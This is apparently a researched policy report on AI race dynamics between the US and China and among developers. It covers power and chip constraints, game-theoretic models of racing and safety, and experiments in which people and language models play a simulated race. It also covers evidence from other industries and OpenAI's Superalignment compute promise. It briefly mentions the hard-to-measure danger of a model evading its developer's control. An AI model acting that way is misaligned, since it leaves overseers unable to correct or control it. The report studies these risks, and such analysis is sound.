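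Ma (2025) argues in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power* that China's difficulty is turning electricity into computing at a reasonable cost. For the next few years, the number of chips is probably the tighter limit. An Asia Times article that appears in Emarat Al Youm's *سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي يكشف نقاط ضعف الصين والولايات المتحدة* notes that cheap energy makes inefficient machines affordable to run but does not help if the machines are unavailable to buy.

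Yet many of China's subsidised computing centres use only 20–30% of their capacity, according to the same article. The state planning agency began to notice the surplus last year, and Beijing responded with a national cloud service to sell the unused capacity. Location may be part of the problem. A government programme steers investment to inland regions with land and spare power, such as Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which is planning about 90 data centres. A distant centre with a few old or mismatched chips is of little use for training a frontier model. It is unclear how many advanced chips the underused centres contain. If they contain many, China could gain compute by managing them better, without waiting for more chips from Huawei or Nvidia.

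### The "electron gap" and its critics

OpenAI has told the US government that an "electron gap" with China threatens the American lead in AI, and that new American energy projects are "trapped in a regulatory chokehold". Elon Musk predicts that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because it adds so much generating capacity. In January 2026 he said that companies outside China would soon, perhaps within the year, make more chips than they could switch on. A few months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company was short of power rather than chips.

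There is good reason to worry that electricity will limit the United States. At the Abilene data centre's efficiency, the chips Nvidia sells in 2026 need about 27 gigawatts. If 72% of them go to the United States, in line with its share of AI compute since 2022, the country needs 19 gigawatts of almost constant supply to run them. It added only about 43 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and other users need some of that. Newer chips do more work per watt, but Google's and Amazon's chips add to the demand. Morgan Stanley has forecast that American data centres could be 44 gigawatts short within three years. McGeady (2025), in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, warns that five years is a very short time in the power sector and urges the government to plan further ahead.

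Other analysts think power causes delays and extra costs that companies can largely overcome. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people believed. Works in Progress contends that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory, since the country has the technical ability to expand its gas production, pipelines and power plants.

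The evidence so far fits this view better. Nvidia still has more orders than it can fill, so its customers presumably expect to have power for the chips. The cloud company CoreWeave installed new chips faster at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, whereas a severe power shortage would have slowed it down. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings in Abilene by September 2026. The rising price of renting a chip is less informative, because a shortage of either chips or power would push it up.

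Many people making these arguments have something to gain. OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia would all profit from faster construction of power plants. Anthropic has also asked the government for faster permits for transmission lines, loans for equipment makers and strategic reserves of turbines. Developers that are raising money have the opposite incentive, to assure investors that the power will arrive on time. In China, state media can present abundant electricity as proof that American export controls will fail, and energy companies can use the same story to sell equipment. The chairman of the turbine maker Ming Yang told Yew and Wen that no other country could copy or surpass his company's work. Rui Ma, whose report that China treats power as a "solved problem" attracted wide attention, said she is not an energy expert.

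The Institute for Progress' method for converting compute into months of lead allows a rough comparison of the two shortages. If a lack of power kept a quarter of American chips switched off, the American compute advantage would fall from 16 times to 12 times and the lead would shrink by about 1.3 months. Delays that continued for years would shrink it more. If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold for two years, while Chinese compute kept growing 3.3-fold, the United States would lose about 2.6 months of its lead. But China could sustain that growth only with many more chips than it can now make, import or rent.

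## When does a race lead rivals to take less care?

A developer with a lead can use part of that lead to work on safety. Whether it does so depends partly on how its rivals would respond, which can be analyzed using game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices. Game-theoretic models show what calculating players would do under stated assumptions, rather than measuring what real companies or governments do. They help identify the facts on which an argument about racing depends.

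### Two teams and a lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that later researchers have often extended. The journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

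score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

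Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat, which gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e). It can also overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as:

s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to:

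s ≤ D ÷ e

If the leader were more careful than this, the second team would overtake it, and if it were less careful, it would add to the risk without improving its chance of winning. The leader therefore chooses safety of D ÷ e, or 1 if D ÷ e is larger than 1, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5 and the lead is the same, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%.

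These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Although the second team never builds its AI, its willingness to take less care determines how careful the leader can be.

The model measures lead and safety in the same units. If complete safety would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. On that scale, the average American lead of seven months over China would allow safety of 0.7 at full enmity. But nobody knows how many months complete safety would take, or whether extra time alone would achieve it.

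### More teams and more information

The full model allows any number of teams, n, and gives each a random capability between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2, so the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Probability of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
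|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no one's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. With µ = 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

The effect of information is less obvious. A team that knows nothing about its position has a 1 in n chance of winning. If it cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1 ÷ µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at:

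s = µ ÷ (e × n)

When two teams don't know their positions, and e = 1 and µ = 2, they choose a safety level of 1, which is complete safety. Once they know their positions, a leader with a close rival has to take less care, and close races are common enough to raise the average risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect of knowing more an information hazard.

Both patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, letting teams see everyone's capability can be safer than letting each see only its own. For two teams at µ = 0.5 and e = 0.2, it lowers the probability of disaster from 72% to 35%. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (µ is large), because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

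### Does the leader or the laggard take the risk?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. The strongest version gives the state a better chance of winning the contest but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

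President Eisenhower faced a similar choice in the Cold War. He authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him first, which made a fast response more certain and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

In the model, a laggard that is far behind, or not very hostile, waits. The race becomes more dangerous if that laggard catches up, because both sides then have a real chance of winning. A hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind can win only by using technology it does not yet understand, so it gambles, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case the danger falls when the laggard catches up. Higher enmity never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would not cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon but that Russia might.

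In the model, safer technology can also raise the total risk. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the leader and the laggard can both hold back if each use of the strongest version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. They then use only the weaker version, even if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use the strongest version. Safety research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements would reduce the total risk again, because both states would already be using the strongest version every time.

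### Racing for a prize that is not worth the risk

Companies may race to reach AGI even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, they race despite this expected loss when the market exceeds a critical size. Market size seems to mean the number of firms, because UChicago Harris (2026), the school of two of the economists, contrasts crowded markets with those that have few players.

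A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a disaster costs every firm 20, and the probability of disaster is 40% whoever wins:

winning: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

losing: 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 20 = −8

Every firm would lose nothing if nobody built AGI, and so would prefer that outcome. But if a rival is going to build AGI regardless, a firm does better by trying to win. Dziuda likewise argues that firms would race at a loss because others are racing and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly sums up the popular case for an arms race as the claim that if we don't build it, they will.

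Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the disaster does not deter such firms. In the example, raising the loss from a disaster from 20 to 200 changes the payoffs to −74 and −80. Winning is still better by 6, because the larger loss lowers both payoffs equally. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players go ahead despite an expected loss, and finds that a worse disaster enlarges this region. On this account, smaller accidents would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

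The cancellation depends on the probability of disaster being the same whatever a firm does. If a disaster meant a loss of 200 and one firm's restraint cut that probability from 40% to 20%, the firm would get −40 by holding back, compared with −74 by winning. A larger potential loss would then be a reason to take care. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players decide whether to race at all, whereas Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will continue.

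Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make the party that deploys an unsafe system liable for both sides' losses. No court could collect after an existential disaster, so the threat of liability would have to deter unsafe deployment beforehand. The second is to share the prize, which makes losing less bad and so has much the same effect as reducing enmity between the rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such an arrangement, a promise to share extreme profits, to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

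### When rivals hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find conditions under which two firms slow down out of self-interest. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle. The further it goes past that level, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

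Both firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. When the danger is high, firms that are level advance together as fast as safety knowledge allows. If one gets ahead, it may race some distance past the safe point, but it then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

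The comparison is simplest when the yearly chance of disaster under racing is constant. The two firms together do better by pacing if:

yearly chance of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits from racing

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum development speed. If racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and g is one half, pacing limits that growth to 10%. Pacing is worth the lost growth if racing carries at least about a 10% chance of disaster a year. A single firm also gains by taking business from its rival, so it may still race when the danger is just above 10%. These firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted harm to the public, they would have reason to slow down at lower levels of danger.

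Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing more likely. Secrecy makes it less likely, because a firm that can hide its latest model for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they model profit-seeking firms.

### How large the effect could be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three developers. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. In a scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, racing developers complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe.

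| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
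| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, which maximises the three developers' combined payoff, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer would wait only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points, because it considers only its own third of the danger its speed adds and loses ground to the others while it waits. Competition for the prize accounts for 39% to 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, depending on which cause Gan removes first. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the range is 20% to 69%.

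These figures are calculations from a scenario, not measurements of how much competition has sped up AI. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the competition so that they choose to, which makes the 18 months an input. The 69 months depend heavily on the assumption that developers lose little by waiting. Developers in the model discount the future by about 3% a year, and their payoffs leave out current sales and what customers lose when progress comes later. Slowing down helps only because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Without that learning, a longer takeoff would just expose people to danger for longer.

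Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

The accord could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every developer raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would respond by moving the rest of their compute into capability research, which would offset part of the benefit. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% share would lower the probability to about 4%. The accord does not require a 25% share, and the model cannot predict how well the audits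 will work.

If one developer alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a credible promise to go slower leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step by slowing down if the winner's prize is large compared with what every surviving developer keeps, and by speeding up if it is small.

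### Why the advice conflicts

Aschenbrenner's case for a large American lead fits the rule that safety equals D ÷ e. The same rule supports his critics, because measures that widen the lead can raise enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so safety is 0.6. If export controls widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5. A larger lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest and recommends cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

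The model of Stafford and colleagues implies another danger. If China could still win by cutting corners on safety and sees an American victory as nearly catastrophic, a wider American lead could push it to take that risk. A much wider lead could make China give up the race. The risk from a policy of building a lead might therefore peak before the policy made anyone safer.

Researchers give conflicting advice on openness because their models let players respond in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information is usually harmful because teams choose once and cannot reward a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps because a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, so neither gains much by speeding up first. Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could get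 ahead. But real developers publish late and keep some methods secret, and Gan does not account for published methods reaching foreign rivals.

Limits on compute can also raise or lower the risk of disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical market size, extra resources can make development safer by leaving more for precautions, but above that size they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

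### Testing the assumptions

Most of these models assume that safety measures slow development. Some precautions do, such as holding back a finished AI system for another month of tests. But a system that ignores its instructions is also a poor product. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, pointed out that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, likewise argue that the ability to check the work of AI agents is becoming a competitive advantage.

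The two-team model would give a different result if the first 0.2 of safety did not slow a team down because the product needed it anyway. A leader with D = 0.3 and e = 1 could then reach safety of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the probability of disaster would fall from 70% to 50%.

But commercial incentives do not push companies to reduce every risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to deploy agents they cannot properly check, because the company keeps the profit while others bear much of the damage. Customers notice a program that crashes every day, but not a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The assumption that safety slows development is therefore most plausible for the rare disasters these models are about.

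The models also assume that a disaster harms all the competitors. A company would have more reason to be careful if a disaster it caused mainly harmed the company itself, through lawsuits or lost customers, and less if it mainly harmed the public. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, suggests that the fight for control of AGI could be a greater near-term danger than a misaligned system, in which case careful engineering would not be enough.

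Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser later releases an unsafe system, the leader's care reduces the total risk by less. For example, if the leader's safety is 0.9, the rival's is 0.5 and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 45%. The leader then has more reason to stay far ahead or to help its rival with safety.

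Competitors also don't know or agree on how large the risk is. The estimates Gan cites range from medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers to 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety work, though they cover different events and periods. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, pacing was worthwhile when the danger was above about 10% a year. A firm that put the danger at 5% would want to race, and a firm that put it at 15% might then have to follow or fall behind. The least worried competitor could therefore determine how fast everyone moves. Competitors can also be wrong about their rivals' beliefs and plans, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists perception versus reality among the main strategic dilemmas for states.

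Finally, models of racing states treat each country as a single player, but the leading American developer may have a much smaller lead over an American rival than over a Chinese one. Suppose it is 0.7 ahead of the Chinese rival, with enmity of 1, and 0.1 ahead of the American one, with enmity of 0.5. The first race would allow it safety of 0.7, but the second limits it to 0.2. A lead over China therefore creates little room for care while American developers race each other this closely. Merging the two American developers, or slowing both equally by regulation, could raise the limit to 0.7, provided that China did not use the delay to catch up.

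## What do experiments and other industries show about competition and safety?

Real people may race differently from the players in game-theoretic models. Researchers have paid volunteers to play a simplified AI race, and economists have measured how competition changed the quality of work in science, banking, hospitals and other fields.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which advances them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advances them 1.5. The unsafe move also immediately earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for the safe move. From the fifth round on, the race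 has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves build up a risk of losing everything earned in the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × unsafe moves ÷ all moves

Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 players from the second round onwards. The last two columns of the table show the expected points for a player who always makes the unsafe move in a nine-round race.

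| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Points against an always-safe rival | Points against an always-unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 12 | 7 |

A player who is always safe would earn 59 points against a safe rival and about 5 against an unsafe one.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were no more careful at 90%. People chose the unsafe move more often at 10%, but this comparison is weak because the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

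The rules partly explain why a higher risk deterred so few people. One unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, it carries only a 10% chance of a setback:

(8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) × 0.9 ≈ 99 points

That is far more than the 59 points from a safe tie. A little risk-taking is therefore worthwhile at every level, but choosing the unsafe move more than half the time at the 90% level is harder to justify.

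The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's behaviour. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks only when both had played safe in the previous round, and this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was to reduce risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so the results need to be tested on new data.

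Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot establish whether competition itself makes people less careful. *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared players with and without rivals. Players gathered evidence before guessing the answer to a problem, and competition led them to guess with less evidence and be wrong more often.

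### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The models also varied less from game to game. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found that people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its games fitted no common pattern. Opus 5 also responded much more sharply to risk than people did, playing unsafe on almost every turn when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

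Telling a model to play a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task was almost unrelated to how they played the race.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. A model can therefore make a plausible move without knowing the state of the race.

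Two of the OpenAI models also played in larger groups:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the group grew. But there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the points for each move. The results therefore don't test the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. They also don't show how AI companies behave, because people run those companies. But they are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people when simulating a race.

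### Role-playing the race

War games include more of the politics. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. It describes races as destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and cybersecurity repeatedly became important.

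These games are useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's work. They are weak evidence of how often races go wrong, because the designers' beliefs about AI shape the rules, the players know what the exercise is about, and no comparison group plays without a race. The findings are also the organisers' impressions rather than measurements of the players' choices.

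### Scientists racing to publish

The most detailed measurements of a real race come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that lists a date for each structure and scores for how well it fits the experimental data. The paper combined three of these scores into an index, which gave it an objective measure of quality that is usually hard to get across research projects.

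To find races, Hill and Stein looked for teams working on the same protein at the same time. They also estimated how attractive each protein had looked to researchers, using a statistical model to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. The model used only facts known in advance, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

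The more attractive proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than the less attractive ones, which had about a 6% chance. Scientists took about two and a half months (11%) less to go from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical attractive protein would rank at about the 24th percentile among the less attractive ones.

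Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, or attract careless scientists. Hill and Stein checked these explanations in several ways:

- Adjusting for the size of the protein, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%.
- Comparing projects led by the same scientist still left a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.
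- Publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aim to map many proteins and publish papers on only 19% of their structures, showed a much smaller drop in quality on attractive proteins. The difference between them and other scientists implies that competition saved over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.
- In a survey experiment, structural biologists expected to spend 17 months on a project if a rival was unlikely and 11 months if one was likely. They also planned slightly fewer checks.

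The comparison with the structural-genomics groups is the most convincing, because a protein that is hard for one group should be hard for the other. The survey varied competition at random, but it recorded only intentions, and only about one in ten of the scientists contacted completed it. However, when Hill and Stein directly compared structures from observed races with the rest, they found almost no difference in quality. They attribute this to poor measurement, because scientists may fear rivals who do not exist or overlook ones who do.

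Scientists who race to publish first compete for a modest prize. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations, and they reported in a 2023 draft that these teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. If scientists rush for a reward of this size, companies could rush more for a prize they consider decisive.

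Later teams usually produced better versions of the poor structures, but this typically required a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

Competition can also add checks. Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) described healthy competition in which rival groups test each other's results and make them more robust. The interviews show what astronomers believe, but they don't measure the effect. Rivals can only check work they can see, and AI companies often keep theirs private.

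### Banks, hospitals, airlines and inspectors

Nineteenth-century American banking provides a natural experiment. Founding a national bank took $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. A town whose population passed 6,000 at a census became harder for new banks to enter, although it otherwise resembled towns just below that threshold. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) found that banks in towns with the lower capital requirement lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail.

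More competition does not always make banks riskier. In the late twentieth century, American states began letting banks open branches statewide. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* that loan losses then fell, as better-run banks took business from worse ones.

English hospitals show both effects within one industry. In the 1990s they competed for contracts and could bargain over prices. Buyers could see waiting times, but the government did not publish each hospital's death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals with more competitors cut waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. In 2006 the government introduced competition with fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that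 death rates then improved more where hospitals had more competitors. With prices fixed, a hospital had to attract patients through quality. Critics doubt that letting patients choose where to have planned operations could have changed emergency heart care so much.

Reputation gives airlines a reason to avoid crashes. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. This incentive depends on investigators publicly establishing the cause. Financial pressure, however, can work against safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents.

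Competition among inspectors can weaken a safety rule. Garages in New York State test whether cars meet pollution limits, and drivers choose the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests and found that garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. A garage that failed a car risked losing the customer, while the harm from passing a polluting car fell on other people.

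Changing who pays inspectors can help make their reports more truthful. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose work was randomly rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

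### Which of these cases resembles frontier AI?

Frontier AI has something in common with each case, but differs from all of them in important ways.

| Case | Like frontier AI | Unlike frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protein research | Credit for being first; less time for checks | Objective quality scores; flaws that others can repair |
| Nineteenth-century banks | Growth through risk; failures that can hurt others | Many small local firms |
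| English hospitals after 2006 | Customers who can switch supplier | Prices fixed by the government |
| Airlines | A costly loss of reputation after a visible failure | Compulsory safety rules and long accident records |
| Vehicle inspections | Harm to outsiders; customers who may prefer leniency | A clear legal limit for each test |

The effect of competition on safety seems to depend most on whether buyers can tell how safe a product is. Customers notice everyday faults in an AI system, but for rare or delayed dangers the market looks more like English hospitals in the 1990s, where waiting times were easier to see than the safety of care. Buyers can easily compare benchmark scores and release dates, but few can judge whether a model would help an attacker or evade its developer's control.

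Making a company pay for its own failures may not be enough to make it careful. Bank owners lost money when their banks failed, and players in the laboratory race risked only their own winnings, yet both groups took considerable risks. Companies have even less incentive to be careful when most of the damage falls on outsiders, as it does with vehicle pollution and might with an AI disaster.

A regulator can stop competitors from cutting safety below a common minimum, as long as someone independent checks compliance. American airlines, for example, need official certification to fly. The main common standard for American frontier developers, the White House accord, is voluntary. It promises outside audits, but these will have the same weakness as New York's garages if developers can choose a lenient auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning auditors at random and paying them from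 a common fund. But a factory's smoke is much easier to check than an AI model's dangers, which nobody yet knows how to measure reliably.

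## Do AI developers invest less in safety when competition tightens?

Safety investment consists of the staff, compute, money and calendar time that a developer spends on making its models safe and secure. A cut could show up in the amount or in the share of the developer's total, and the two can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If a developer growing that fast started with 10 units of safety compute out of 100 and doubled the safety part within a year, its safety researchers would have twice the compute but half the share:

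20 ÷ 400 = 5%

The amount a developer invests in safety matters more than safety's share of its total investment when the money goes to research whose results apply to every model. Checking and monitoring depend more on the share, because the number of models and agents to check grows with the company.

No frontier developer appears to publish audited figures over time for any of these measures. Publicly listed companies do not have to, because American accounting rules require them to disclose their total research and development expense but not the share spent on safety. The evidence therefore comes from company announcements, press reports and former employees. Most of it concerns OpenAI, perhaps because its staff have talked to reporters more than staff at other developers have.

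### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its quarterly budget was far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

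OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had already answered Leike's public criticism by thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model".

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the compute in the last year. All these readings start from what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but its reported power capacity about tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If its capacity at the end of 2023 roughly matched what it had secured that July, even a promise kept in full would have become a small part of the total:

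| Reading of the promise | Share of capacity, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Newer chips do more computing per watt, which would lower the later shares. Chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received in July 2023 would raise all the shares.

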